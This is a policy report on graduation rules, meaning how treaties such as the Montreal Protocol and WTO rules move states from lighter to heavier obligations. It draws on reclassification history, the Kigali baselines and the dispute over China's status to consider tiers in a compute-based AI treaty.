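# Graduation rules: how treaties move states to heavier obligations as they develop, and what an AI treaty would need

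## What is a graduation rule, and why would an AI treaty need one?

A graduation rule is the part of an international regime that determines when a country must give up lighter obligations or special help and take on heavier duties. Many regimes deliberately treat their members unequally. The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals gives developing countries later deadlines, world trade rules give them longer to adapt, and a World Bank fund makes grants and cheap loans to the poorest. But countries develop, and a group that started out poor may include fairly rich members after some decades. Trade officials have used "graduation" in several senses, as UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, observed in a paper on tariff preferences. In its plainest sense, it means a party's move from a lighter tier to a heavier one, where a tier is a class of parties that share the same obligations or benefits.

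An AI treaty would have the same problem if it based each state's duties on what that state can build. Suppose states able to train the most powerful models had to admit inspectors and account for their chips, while all others only had to file a short annual report. A state in the second group then buys enough chips to train such a model. Without a graduation rule, it keeps its light duties until the members amend the treaty, and an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it.

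The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms that recur in discussions of such a treaty. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, so it moves even when a particular state makes no progress. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a state can obtain a capable model without training one.

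A state's AI capability can also change fast. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside a treaty that was well behind, has just acquired the chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and is starting to build the data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier site was 12 months, and the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took around 4 months. Signing a treaty would not by itself slow construction, so these figures also roughly indicate how soon a member in a lighter tier could outgrow that tier.

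No treaty in force is known to have tiers of this kind. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Its risk provisions apply to AI systems in general, regardless of a model's capabilities. Eight of the jurisdictions in that study had negotiated or signed the convention, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

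Several published proposals contain thresholds or tiers, but these mostly apply to AI systems rather than states. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has a Moratorium Threshold, a limit on computing power beyond which no party may develop a system, and a separate Danger Threshold that triggers national regulation. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation, higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards, and very high-risk AI would face the tightest limits. The first article of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) distinguishes between states, but only between parties and non-parties. Only parties may do certain AI work, under international supervision. In *Regulating AI Across Borders*,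 Ullah and Sohail (2025) include "tiered obligations" among the design features of the binding treaty they want.

A treaty that sorts models can work without a graduation rule for duties that attach to a model, such as a safety test, because a state acquires the duty when one of its companies trains a model above the threshold. But some duties fall on states and require arrangements that must exist before training starts, such as an inspection agreement, a national register of chips, or a law that lets a regulator stop a training run. No government can set these up in the week when training starts. A treaty can impose such duties on every member from the first day or by tier, and the concentration of computing power favors tiers. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), in its coverage of the panel's preliminary findings, reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of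 the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. Setting up full inspections in every other country would cost a great deal and, for now, uncover little.

### The parts of a rule

A complete graduation rule has seven parts, although plenty of working regimes lack one or more of them. It starts with a criterion, the quantity or fact by which the regime sorts its parties: income per person, for example, or training compute. The threshold is the value of that criterion at which a party's tier should change. Negotiators can agree on a criterion and still quarrel for years over the threshold. A book review on Afronomicslaw, a site about international economic law and Africa, discusses a scheme by the scholar Ukpe in which countries would lose special trade treatment automatically as their capacities grew. Ukpe concedes that how and where to set the thresholds fairly is one of the thorniest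 problems left. (Graduation is automatic when it follows from meeting the criteria, without a vote or the party's consent.)

A graduation rule needs someone to measure the parties and decide when one has moved to heavier obligations. One office may do both, or a statistical agency may supply the figures to a committee of governments, which can then find reasons to delay. Where graduation is automatic, there is almost nothing left to decide, so parties argue over the measurements instead.

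The remaining parts concern time. A confirmation period is how long a party must stay past the threshold before the regime treats the change as real, so that one good year or one bad figure does not settle the matter. A transition period runs from the decision until the new obligations take full effect. The route back covers whether a party that has graduated may return to the lighter tier, on what evidence, and who judges the request. Drafters cannot simply copy the lengths of these periods from one field to another. A confirmation period of several years may suit national income, which seldom doubles quickly, but may be useless for computer chips, because a party's stock of them can double quickly.

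### Four ways of assigning tiers

Regimes differ most in how a party comes to be in its tier to begin with. Four methods cover nearly all the cases:

- Numerical criterion: the Montreal Protocol ties a developing country's later deadlines to a ceiling on its consumption of certain ozone-depleting chemicals per person.
- Self-declaration: each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decides for itself whether it is a developing country.
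- Fixed list: an annex to the 1992 UN climate convention names the countries that must take the lead in cutting emissions.
- Criteria combined with judgment: UN experts measure the least developed countries against set criteria, but also weigh each country's circumstances before recommending that it leave the category.

The methods differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under a purely numerical rule, a country that crosses the threshold moves to heavier obligations by default, and those who want it to stay where it is must act. Under a fixed list or self-declaration, it stays where it is unless those who want it to move amend the list or persuade it. Criteria with judgment lie in between, since the parties must take up the question at a scheduled review but can decide either way.

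Defaults of this kind also affect other countries. According to Third World Resurgence, Paraguay has complained at the WTO that self-classification without graduation criteria makes it hard for members to agree on any new rules. Presumably, governments are reluctant to grant generous exceptions if any competitor can claim them indefinitely. The Loop's *The unmaking of developing countries' special rights in global trade politics* describes three ways WTO negotiators could respond. They could agree on a formula for what makes an economy developing, write an explicit list of beneficiaries, or tailor commitments to each country, much as the Paris climate agreement does. Tailoring removes the tiers, and so the need for graduation, but negotiators must then settle each country's duties separately and reopen them whenever the country changes.

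### The income measure that many rules borrow

The most common numerical criterion is gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is the income a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by its population. On 1 July each year the World Bank uses it to sort the world's economies into four income groups. The Bank converts national currencies into US dollars by its "Atlas" method, which smooths short-term swings in exchange rates. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current thresholds, and the World Bank's list for the preceding fiscal year gives the older ones.

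| Income group | GNI per capita in 2024 (groups from July 2025) | GNI per capita in 2025 (groups from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,135 or less | $1,175 or less |
| Lower-middle | $1,136 to $4,495 | $1,176 to $4,635 |
| Upper-middle | $4,496 to $13,935 | $4,636 to $14,375 |
| High | more than $13,935 | more than $14,375 |

The thresholds rose by a little over 3% between the two releases. The World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* explains that the Bank adjusts them to keep their real value constant. A country just above a threshold can therefore drop to a lower group while its income in dollars is rising slowly.

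The World Bank's income groups impose no duties, so "analytical purposes" is a fair description. They matter because other institutions use them to decide who can get cheap loans or development aid, though income group is seldom the only criterion. For example, the Bank's fiscal 2026 lists included Guyana as both a high-income economy and a borrower from the International Development Association (IDA), the fund for poor countries.

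Six of 218 economies moved up in July 2026 and none moved down, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). Four of them moved up for reasons most people would recognise as development or recovery. Viet Nam's GNI grew by an average of 10% a year between 2021 and 2025, with exports rising by more than 15% in each of the last two years. The Philippines had five years of broad growth averaging 5.8%. Micronesia grew modestly after a long recovery from the pandemic. Sri Lanka was recovering from the economic collapse of 2022 and only just crossed the threshold. Confirmation periods are meant for cases like Sri Lanka's, but the Bank's classification doesn't have one.

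Jordan and Togo, by contrast, moved up mainly because their statistics were revised. Jordan's statistical office rebased its national accounts, with new surveys and wider coverage, and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than it had thought. Growth of 2.8% in 2025 contributed less. Togo rose from the low-income group to the lower-middle group because its population estimate fell. Togo First's *UN revises Togo population data* (2026) reported that the UN Population Division had cut the estimate by nearly 12% on 19 January 2026, after studying the detailed results of the 2022 census. Dividing the same national income by 12% fewer people raises income per person by around 13%, so Togo could change groups without earning more.

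Data revisions can also move a country into a lower income group. Namibia was the only country to move down in July 2025, and the World Bank's *Understanding country income* (2025) attributes much of the change to an upward revision of 13.8% in its population. Namibia's GNI per capita fell by 12.9%, and the population revision alone would have lowered it by about 12%.

Jordan's economy had presumably been larger than the old figures showed for some time, so the revision corrected a classification that may have been wrong for years. But a sudden correction is awkward in a regime with real obligations, because a government that planned for lighter duties must meet heavier ones without any new wealth. The same could happen under an AI treaty if inspectors found an undeclared data centre. The estimate of the state's computing power would jump on the day of the inspection, even though the state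 might have had that power for a year.

Togo's case also shows how long data can take to arrive. Togo changed group more than three years after the census, and the figures passed through its census-takers, the UN and the World Bank on the way. The reporting lag is this delay between a change in a party's situation and the data that show it. The Bank's system has a lag even when statistics are prompt. The groups announced in July 2026 are based on income in 2025 and stay in place until the end of June 2027, 18 months after that year ended, whatever happens to a country's figures in between.

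Some countries can't be classified because data are missing. Our World in Data notes that the World Bank didn't classify Venezuela from 2021 to 2024, or Ethiopia in 2024, because it lacked recent figures. Such gaps are a minor problem in a statistical table, but in a treaty with inspections they would give countries a reason to stop reporting, unless the rule placed any party that didn't report in the heavier tier.

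### Does the rule work?

To learn from regimes as different as ozone control and development lending, treaty drafters need to judge them by the same tests. A graduation rule works if it moves the right states to heavier obligations, moves them in time, and doesn't drive them out of the regime.

To move the right states, a graduation rule must avoid leaving a state in the lighter tier after the state has outgrown it, and avoid promoting a state too early. Finke studies the reverse problem, when a treaty that limits training compute should relax the limit, and asks that the conditions for relaxing it be accurate even when interested parties try to game them. The most important facts, such as how dangerous a capability is, are harder to verify without dispute than numbers like income or electricity use. Finke expects a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in general.

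A graduation rule's total delay is the sum of the reporting lag, the confirmation period, the time needed to reach a decision and the transition period. Whether the rule acts in time depends on how long that delay is relative to how fast the criterion changes. An 18-month delay is tolerable for national income. But Finke puts American frontier models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a rule with the same delay could finish reclassifying a state long after the state had caught up with the models that prompted the concern.

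The last test is participation. Treaty designers have long faced the dilemma that the more a treaty demands, the fewer states want to join. Lighter duties for developing countries can soften this dilemma, and *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making* (Farias and Roger, 2023) examines how such provisions reshape it in environmental agreements. Graduation removes part of the incentive to join. A state that reads the graduation clause may refuse to sign, and one that has already joined may withdraw or quietly break the rules. Finke argues that violations are more likely when a treaty leaves its members too little sovereignty, and that states will want a plausible way out because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

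These tests conflict. An automatic rule is quick, but it is also the most likely to promote a state because of a revised estimate and leave its government feeling cheated. A committee can make allowances but takes longer. The weight each test deserves depends on how much the parties fear AI. Finke ranks accuracy first, then the preservation of sovereignty, then verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments come to regard AI much as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that worry less will guard their sovereignty more closely and will accept an automatic rule only if the threshold seems a long way off.

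## What happened when the Montreal Protocol set a numerical threshold?

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. From early on, the treaty had most parts of a graduation rule: a numerical criterion, a threshold, and an office that collected the figures and applied the threshold. In practice, the threshold let countries into the tier with lighter obligations, including some that had started outside it. The five countries on record as leaving that tier all asked to leave.

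### How Article 5 sorts countries

The lighter tier takes its name from Article 5 of the treaty. To qualify, a country must be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kg per person per year of the chemicals in Annex A. Annex A is the treaty's original list of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. The treaty text on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* page gives qualifying countries ten more years to comply with the controls. A country could qualify when it joined or at any later time until 1 January 1999.

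In 1990 the parties added Annex B, which covers more CFCs and two solvents and has a separate limit of 0.2 kg per person. A country doesn't need to be below this limit to enter the tier, but it must not exceed it afterward. The 0.3 kg limit for Annex A applies both at entry and afterward. An Article 5 party that exceeds either limit breaks the treaty, but the text doesn't specify whether it also loses its place in the tier.

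The tier also determines who pays whom. Since 1990 the treaty's Multilateral Fund has covered Article 5 parties' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and the remaining parties finance it. A country that left Article 5 would therefore lose its extra time and its access to the Fund, and would be billed for contributions.

Because the limit is per person, small rich countries cross it at a much lower total than large ones. Malta had roughly 360,000 people in 1990, so it would have crossed the threshold at about 108 tonnes a year. China had over 1.1 billion and could have used more than 330,000 tonnes. The limit was a reasonable measure of whether a population was living like a rich one, but a poor measure of harm to the ozone layer.

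The other test, being a developing country, has no numerical threshold. The parties adopted a list of 130 developing countries at their first meeting and added Turkey at their third.

### The flaw in the threshold

Governments supplied the data themselves. A new party had three months to report its consumption for 1986, the base year, and then had to report each year's figures by the end of the following September. The Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent office, compared the figures with the threshold. If a developing country sent no data, the Secretariat classified it temporarily using whatever information was available.

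By September 1993 this procedure had put nine developing countries outside Article 5: Bahrain, Brunei, Cyprus, Kuwait, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993), a note for that year's meeting of the parties, describes the strength of the evidence for each classification. Cyprus, Singapore and South Korea had reported consumption above the limit. Brunei, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had reported no data, so the Secretariat had relied on its own information. Bahrain and Malta had recently sent figures for 1991 that put them below the limit.

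Some governments changed tier by revising their data. In June 1991 the Secretariat reported that Jordan's figures placed it outside Article 5. Jordan objected that its earlier report had been wrong, the parties gave it time to produce a better one, and the new figures put it inside Article 5. Bahrain's first submission, in November 1990, had also shown consumption above the limit. In February 1993 Bahrain corrected its base-year figures, added those for 1991, and became eligible. Neither case proves bad faith, since a small government new to such reporting could easily get the numbers wrong. But the Secretariat saw the danger and suggested that the parties should not approve any reclassification based on corrected data if it brought financial or other advantages. It thought Jordan should perhaps be the last exception.

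The reporting lag added to the problem. Figures for 1991 were due by 30 September 1992, but Malta and Bahrain sent theirs in early 1993, after the parties had already set both countries' contributions to the Fund for that year. The Secretariat pointed out that the parties might not have billed them at all if the data had arrived on time. Some cases like this would have occurred even if every country had reported on time, because a country could fall below the threshold in January and have no duty to report it until September of the next year.

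A deeper problem with the criterion was that countries could meet it by obeying the stricter rules. Countries outside Article 5 had to phase out halons by 1 January 1994 and the other chemicals in Annexes A and B by 1 January 1996. Any of the nine that did so would soon be using less than 0.3 kg per person, and would then qualify for the lighter tier. Countries could still qualify for three years after the main phase-out date. A country that had met the strict schedule could then claim the right to a slower one, stop paying into the Fund and ask it for money.

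The Secretariat asked the nine governments whether they would use the ten-year delay if they were reclassified. It also asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels how using the delay would affect the ozone layer. The Fund's staff estimated that phasing out consumption in the nine countries would cost about $450 million, and closing South Korea's production plants another $186 million. By comparison, the nine countries' contributions for 1993 came to about $2.5 million.

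Any treaty that sorts parties by the same quantity it makes them reduce would have this flaw. Suppose an AI treaty put states in the heavier tier for training models above a compute threshold, and then banned them from training such models. A state that complied would drop below the threshold within a year and could ask for lighter inspections, although it would still have its chips, data centres and engineers.

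### What the parties decided

The parties had already turned down a chance to write a clearer rule at their 1992 meeting, when they took note of a working group's advice not to adopt criteria for classifying countries as developing in future. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7*, they would instead consider each application individually.

At the same meeting, the parties adopted *Decision IV/15*, under which they consider Article 5 parties that exceed the consumption limit case by case, "when requested to do so by the developing country". The non-compliance committee can then look for an "amicable solution", such as a schedule of reductions with technical and financial help. A country over the threshold therefore had to raise the matter itself and could expect help if it did, so the decision removed any automatic graduation that Article 5 might have contained.

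In November 1993 the parties considered the nine countries in the Secretariat's note. *Decision V/4* listed six of them as outside Article 5 because they consumed more than 0.3 kg per person, but allowed their classification to be revised if new data warranted it. It moved Malta and Bahrain into Article 5 from 1991, so the decision came more than 22 months after the end of the year whose data it used. Brunei, the ninth country, was in neither group.

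A year later the parties adopted a fuller set of principles in *Decision VI/5*. One principle addresses the Jordan problem: a government may still correct its figures for a given year, with an explanation, but the correction can't change the country's class for that year. The parties also allowed the Secretariat to classify a country as an Article 5 party without complete data for only two years, plus at most two more if the country had sought help with its reporting.

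The parties dealt less directly with the flaw in the threshold. A country that started outside Article 5 and later qualified could use whatever remained of the ten-year grace period and would not have to contribute to the Fund, but the parties urged such countries not to ask the Fund to pay for their national programmes. These principles did not apply to a country that the Secretariat had put outside Article 5 for lack of data, if complete data later proved the classification wrong. Countries that had started in the heavier tier could still move to the lighter one after meeting their obligations, but they had less to gain from doing so.

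The decision also rewarded countries that hadn't paid. The parties agreed to disregard unpaid contributions for years in which a country turned out to qualify for Article 5. Bahrain had paid nothing for 1991 to 1993 and owed about $69,000. Malta had paid in full, about $28,000, and Decision VI/5 contains no provision for refunds. The Secretariat had warned that any principle might have to apply equally to countries that had paid and countries that hadn't. The sums were trivial, but a government that expected to be reclassified would have learned to withhold its contributions.

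After 1994 the parties continued to handle status individually, as they had chosen to do in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification*, an index of every decision on the subject, includes applications for developing-country status from Georgia, Moldova and South Africa before the 1999 cut-off, and from Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan after it. It also lists five requests to leave the list of developing countries:

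- Slovenia in 2000
- Malta in 2004
- Cyprus in 2005
- Romania in 2007
- Croatia in 2013

All five countries joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013. That is probably the main reason they asked to leave Article 5, since EU membership would have brought them under the EU's own rules on these chemicals, whatever their status under the treaty. Malta had even used its consumption data to get into Article 5, then asked to leave about a decade later. These exits show that states will graduate voluntarily when they want something they can't get in the lighter tier, but not that a threshold can make an unwilling state move.

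### The attempt to move China

The United States tested that in 2023 by proposing that the parties reclassify China. The idea came from the US Senate while it was considering whether to ratify the Kigali Amendment, which was adopted in 2016 to bring hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the treaty. HFCs replaced earlier refrigerants and don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China's developing country status* reports that senators voted 96–0 for a declaration that China is not a developing country and that UN bodies should not treat it as one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024) reports that Congress later extended the demand to all treaties through the defence law for fiscal 2024.

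The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argued for the proposal on grounds of cost. Article 5 parties can keep using HFCs long after American firms must switch to more expensive substitutes. They can also draw on the Multilateral Fund, to which the United States is the largest contributor.

When the parties met in Nairobi in October 2023, China asked them to delete the item from the agenda. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023), China's delegate called the proposal an attempt to politicise the treaty and argued that it undermined trust built over 36 years. The American delegate replied that China had become one of the world's largest economies, that the parties had reclassified countries before, and that blocking the item on procedural grounds would set a bad precedent.

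Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau insisted that a country should change tier only by nominating itself. Cuba and Venezuela worried about the precedent. Kuwait wanted any reclassification to consider more than economic growth, and Bahrain recalled that all earlier decisions had been based on consumption. Both countries had a stake in the outcome, since they had once been outside Article 5 and now benefited from being in it. Australia and Canada supported keeping the item on the agenda, but only on procedural grounds. Japan came closest to the American position, arguing that the treaty's financial arrangements should reflect changes in countries' economic standing.

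Bahrain's argument is the closest to the text of Article 5, but by then the threshold barely separated one country from another. Parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count, so almost any country, including the United States, would now fall below 0.3 kg per person. The only test that could still separate China from Brazil or Ghana was whether it was a developing country, and the parties had decided in 1992 not to set criteria for that. The American delegation could describe how China had changed, but it could not cite a rule that made the change decisive.

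EU governments had spent the previous two months discussing how to respond, and the online archive ToxicDocs holds some of their emails. Few officials defended China's status on its merits. Sweden thought China should no longer count as a developing country, and Finland thought the world's second-largest economy shouldn't need the Fund. The Czech Republic offered to co-sponsor the American proposal. Poland welcomed it and wanted to go further, because by its analysis a group of Article 5 parties had outgrown the status.

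Most of the others held back anyway. German officials gave the fullest reasons. They wrote that the proposal had little chance because the parties had always decided by consensus and China would not agree. It might also be taken as an affront and endanger the Kigali Amendment, whose first limits for developing countries were about to take effect. They objected that it singled out China when Chile, Uruguay and Saudi Arabia also kept Article 5 status, and said China's cooperation mattered most because it produced and used by far the most of the controlled chemicals. Finland added that it didn't want to jeopardize the extensive voluntary measures China had only recently agreed to after an episode of illegal CFC emissions. Both governments suspected that the proposal was largely for a domestic audience.

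Swedish officials understood the change to mean that China would take on all the duties of a developed country from 1 January 2025, with no transition period. Its required cut in HCFCs, an older family of refrigerants, would rise from 67.5% to 100%, and its obligation on HFCs would go from a freeze to a 40% reduction. No government could rebuild its air-conditioning industry in 14 months, so the proposal as drafted would have put China in breach almost as soon as it passed. Officials from another government thought developed-country duties might be acceptable in future, after a reasonable transition period and a technical study.

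The emails also show confusion about the existing rule. Finland's lawyers read Article 5 as covering only countries on the OECD's list of those eligible for aid. On that reading, China might lose its Article 5 status automatically as it grew richer. But Chile and the other countries that Germany named had already left the list and kept their status. France and Finland also disagreed about whether China's income had crossed the OECD's threshold. If allied governments with expert staff read a treaty this differently after more than 30 years, its graduation clause has little effect.

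In Nairobi the parties kept the item on the agenda in brackets, pending informal talks. Most participants expected that "we will not discuss it for a long time", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). They seem to have been right. When delegates adopted the agenda in 2024, they postponed a classification question, but it was Palestine's request for Article 5 status, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024). They postponed it again a year later, and the United States and Israel restated their reservations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Neither account of the agenda mentions China's status. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali covers a $695 million replenishment of the Fund and other outcomes, but not reclassification.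 Two months before that meeting, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still compared China's record with that of developing nations in *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026).

### Keeping the status and giving up the money

Some rich Article 5 parties have instead accepted part of what graduation would involve. In the emails in ToxicDocs, French officials said that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates remain in Article 5, so they can follow the slower schedule and don't have to contribute to the Fund, but in return they don't apply to it for money. They reached this arrangement by mutual agreement, without a formal decision, and France suggested exploring the same for China. German officials believed China already had a similar informal understanding with the United States, under which it waived funding for its HFC phase-down.

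Poland and Finland wanted to make the separation between funding and deadlines explicit. Poland proposed that reclassified countries should lose financial assistance for HFCs but keep the schedules agreed in Kigali, because it thought other parties would never accept a change to the schedules. Finland suggested moving a country out of Article 5 on similar terms, with the Fund still paying for a few activities so that information kept flowing. Separating the two is sensible for any regime with tiers, because donors care most about the money and the country concerned cares most about its deadlines, so bundling them invites a fight over both. If the separation is only informal, a government can withdraw from it whenever it likes, and outsiders have trouble knowing what it promised.

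German officials listed Singapore among the countries that still had Article 5 status, but Finnish officials replied that Singapore and South Korea, two other wealthy Asian economies, had voluntarily changed theirs. The Secretariat's index of decisions supports the German account, since it contains a request to leave Article 5 from each of the five European countries but none from Singapore or South Korea. Both were outside Article 5 in 1993, but Decision V/4 allowed their classification to be revised in light of new data. Most likely they moved into the lighter tier as their consumption fell, and the Finnish officials confused giving up funding with giving up Article 5 status.

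The later history of the nine countries suggests that the Secretariat was right to worry in 1993.

| Country | Evidence in September 1993 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 1991 data below the limit | In Article 5 from 1991 |
| Malta | 1991 data below the limit | In Article 5 from 1991; asked to leave the developing-country list in 2004 |
| Cyprus | Own data above the limit | Asked to leave the developing-country list in 2005 |
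| Singapore | Own data above the limit | No request to leave; probably in Article 5 |
| South Korea | Own data above the limit | No request to leave; probably in Article 5 |
| Brunei | No data submitted | Asked for Article 5 status in 1997 |
| Kuwait | No data submitted | Represented Article 5 parties on the Fund's executive committee in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | No data submitted | In Article 5 by 2023, without asking for funding |
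| United Arab Emirates | No data submitted | In Article 5 by 2023, without asking for funding |

At least five of the nine, including some of the world's richest states, moved to the lighter tier at some point. It is harder to tell how many did so by phasing out the chemicals. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had sent no figures by 1993, so better data might have shown that they were below the threshold all along.

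Mismatches also occur in the other direction. Swedish officials pointed out in 2023 that Azerbaijan pays into the Fund although it is eligible for development aid. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Azerbaijan, which ratified the Kigali Amendment in late 2025, asked the other parties in July 2026 to clarify its status and raised practical problems such as how to set its baseline.

### Two groups with fixed dates

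In the parties' other compromise, the Kigali Amendment, negotiators split the Article 5 tier into two groups, each with its own baseline and dates, rather than trying to decide which developing countries had outgrown Article 5. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The split came from bargaining over baselines. A baseline is the level of past consumption from which a country measures its cuts, so where use is growing, later years give a higher baseline and make the cuts easier. Developing countries had put forward five proposals. Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* reported during the talks that these had merged into two, once China and others accepted an average of 2020 to 2022 and the remaining countries held out for 2024 to 2026. In the final agreement, the earlier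 dates became the default, and India and the Gulf states were among the few to get the later ones. Both groups add 65% of their HCFC baseline to the HFC average.

| Maximum HFC consumption, as a share of baseline | Group 1 (baseline 2020–2022) | Group 2 (baseline 2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (freeze) | 2024–2028 | 2028–2031 |
| 90% | 2029–2034 | 2032–2036 |
| 80% | – | 2037–2041 |
| 70% | 2035–2039 | 2042–2046 |
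| 50% | 2040–2044 | – |
| Final level | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

China therefore took on heavier duties than India, and earlier, without anyone having to declare that it was no longer a developing country. Its schedule is still far behind the developed countries' schedule, which required them to be 40% below their baseline by 2025. Group 1 doesn't pass that point until 2040. The groups also don't follow wealth very closely, since the Gulf states are much richer than most of Group 1.

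Basing limits on future use gives countries a reason to use more in the baseline years, which were 2020 to 2022 for Group 1 of the Article 5 parties. HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties started falling in 2023, the year after that period closed, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The timing fits countries having built up their baselines, but it also fits firms preparing for the 2024 freeze. The pandemic had the opposite effect on some countries, whose consumption fell so far that their baselines came out too low, even though they were averaged over three years. In 2023 the parties agreed not to examine eight of these countries, including Cuba, Rwanda and Mongolia, for compliance with the HFC limits until data for 2026 were available.

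Fixed dates, unlike the threshold, have nevertheless moved Article 5 parties to heavier obligations. These parties had to freeze HCFC consumption in 2013 and cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance, mainly for servicing old equipment. All 147 remain in Article 5 and face these dates. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group otherwise critical of how the Fund operates, reports in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that they are ahead of schedule as a group. The Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets.

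This works because all the parties are heading for nearly the same end point, and because the Fund pays many of them to reach it. A country's tier affects when it gets there and who pays. The drawback is that the schedule does not depend on how fast a country develops. The dates for Group 1 are based on a judgment made in 2016 and run to 2045. China will keep them however rich it becomes, unless the parties agree to adjust the schedule for the whole group or China asks to leave.

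## What happens when WTO members declare their own status?

WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. Those that are get lighter rules, longer deadlines and practical help, known together as special and differential treatment. WTO agreements don't define "developing country", so a member can keep the status for as long as it likes. Only the least developed countries have to meet criteria, which the UN sets. Since 2019 the United States has tried and failed to get criteria for other developing countries. Several governments have nevertheless promised to stop asking for new special treatment, including China and South Korea, which both still call themselves developing countries at the WTO.

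### What the status is worth

*An Undifferentiated WTO* (2019), the United States paper that opened the current dispute, reports that the WTO Secretariat has counted 145 special provisions. Some have clear practical value. A developing country can keep safeguards, which are emergency restrictions on imports, for two years longer than other members, according to *Developing Country Status Up for Debate at WTO*, a briefing by the law firm Kelley Drye. Most developing countries can also give farmers trade-distorting subsidies worth up to 10% of the value of production before the money counts against a limit, compared with 5% for developed countries.

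In a joint paper reproduced by Raja (2019) in *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries*, China, India, South Africa and Venezuela complained that most of the other provisions are "best endeavour" clauses. Such clauses call for rich members to try to help but don't oblige them to succeed.

The status matters most when members write new rules. In 2013, they created a mechanism to check whether governments were using protectionist measures to block farm imports that their quotas should have admitted at a low tariff. The mechanism bound only developed members. According to the United States, this was the first time members had used development status to exempt every self-declared developing country from a new commitment, rather than give them a smaller cut or more time.

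The WTO's website says that other members can challenge a member's decision to use provisions for developing countries. An older WTO page, *Least-developed countries*, notes that not all WTO bodies automatically accept self-selection. But International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Could WTO Members Challenge In the Dispute Settlement Process the Self-Election Status* (2017) said there was no known challenge of this kind in WTO case law. A government that brought one would have to persuade judges to apply a definition of "developing country", although WTO members never wrote one.

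Existing members have much more power when a country applies to join, because they can withhold their agreement until it accepts strict terms. China joined in 2001 as a self-declared developing country, but Lenk points out in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that China had to accept far stricter terms than most others with that status. For instance, its exemption for farm subsidies is 8.5% rather than 10%.

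When Taiwan joined the WTO under the name Chinese Taipei, it promised not to claim any right granted to developing countries. According to the United States, Taiwan later used another label, "recently acceded member", to seek smaller tariff cuts than developing countries would make in the Doha Round of trade talks, which began in 2001. According to the joint paper by China and its partners, the average industrial tariff of the WTO's original members was three times that of members who joined later. A country's obligations can therefore depend as much on when it joined as on how poor it is.

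### The American criteria

In February 2019 the United States proposed a rule that would have taken the choice away from many members. Under the version it circulated that November, the United States' *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019), a member could not use special treatment in current or future negotiations, or in the agreements they produced, if it met any one of four criteria:

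- It belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or had begun the process of joining.
- It belonged to the G20 group of large economies.
- The World Bank had classified it as high-income for three consecutive years.
- It had accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods for three consecutive years.

Graduation would have been automatic, with a confirmation period for the two criteria that depend on changing data. The draft had no transition period, but members would have kept their rights under existing agreements, so they would not have had to change any law immediately. It also had no explicit way for a country to regain special treatment if its income or trade later shrank. Any member could still have raised "particular needs" during a negotiation, so an excluded country would have had to argue for each exception separately.

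The United States argued that some members had outgrown developing-country status. Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and Israel all claimed to be developing countries. Kazakhstan, which the UN ranked in its top group for human development, first claimed the status when it wanted longer to carry out a new agreement on customs procedures. China's economy had grown by 587% between 1995 and 2017. Like Paraguay, the United States blamed self-declaration for failed talks, because large exporters used the status to avoid making meaningful offers. *Trade and Development in the WTO* (2022) also records calls for change from Canada, Japan and the EU, which thought it unsustainable that two thirds of the members claimed special treatment.

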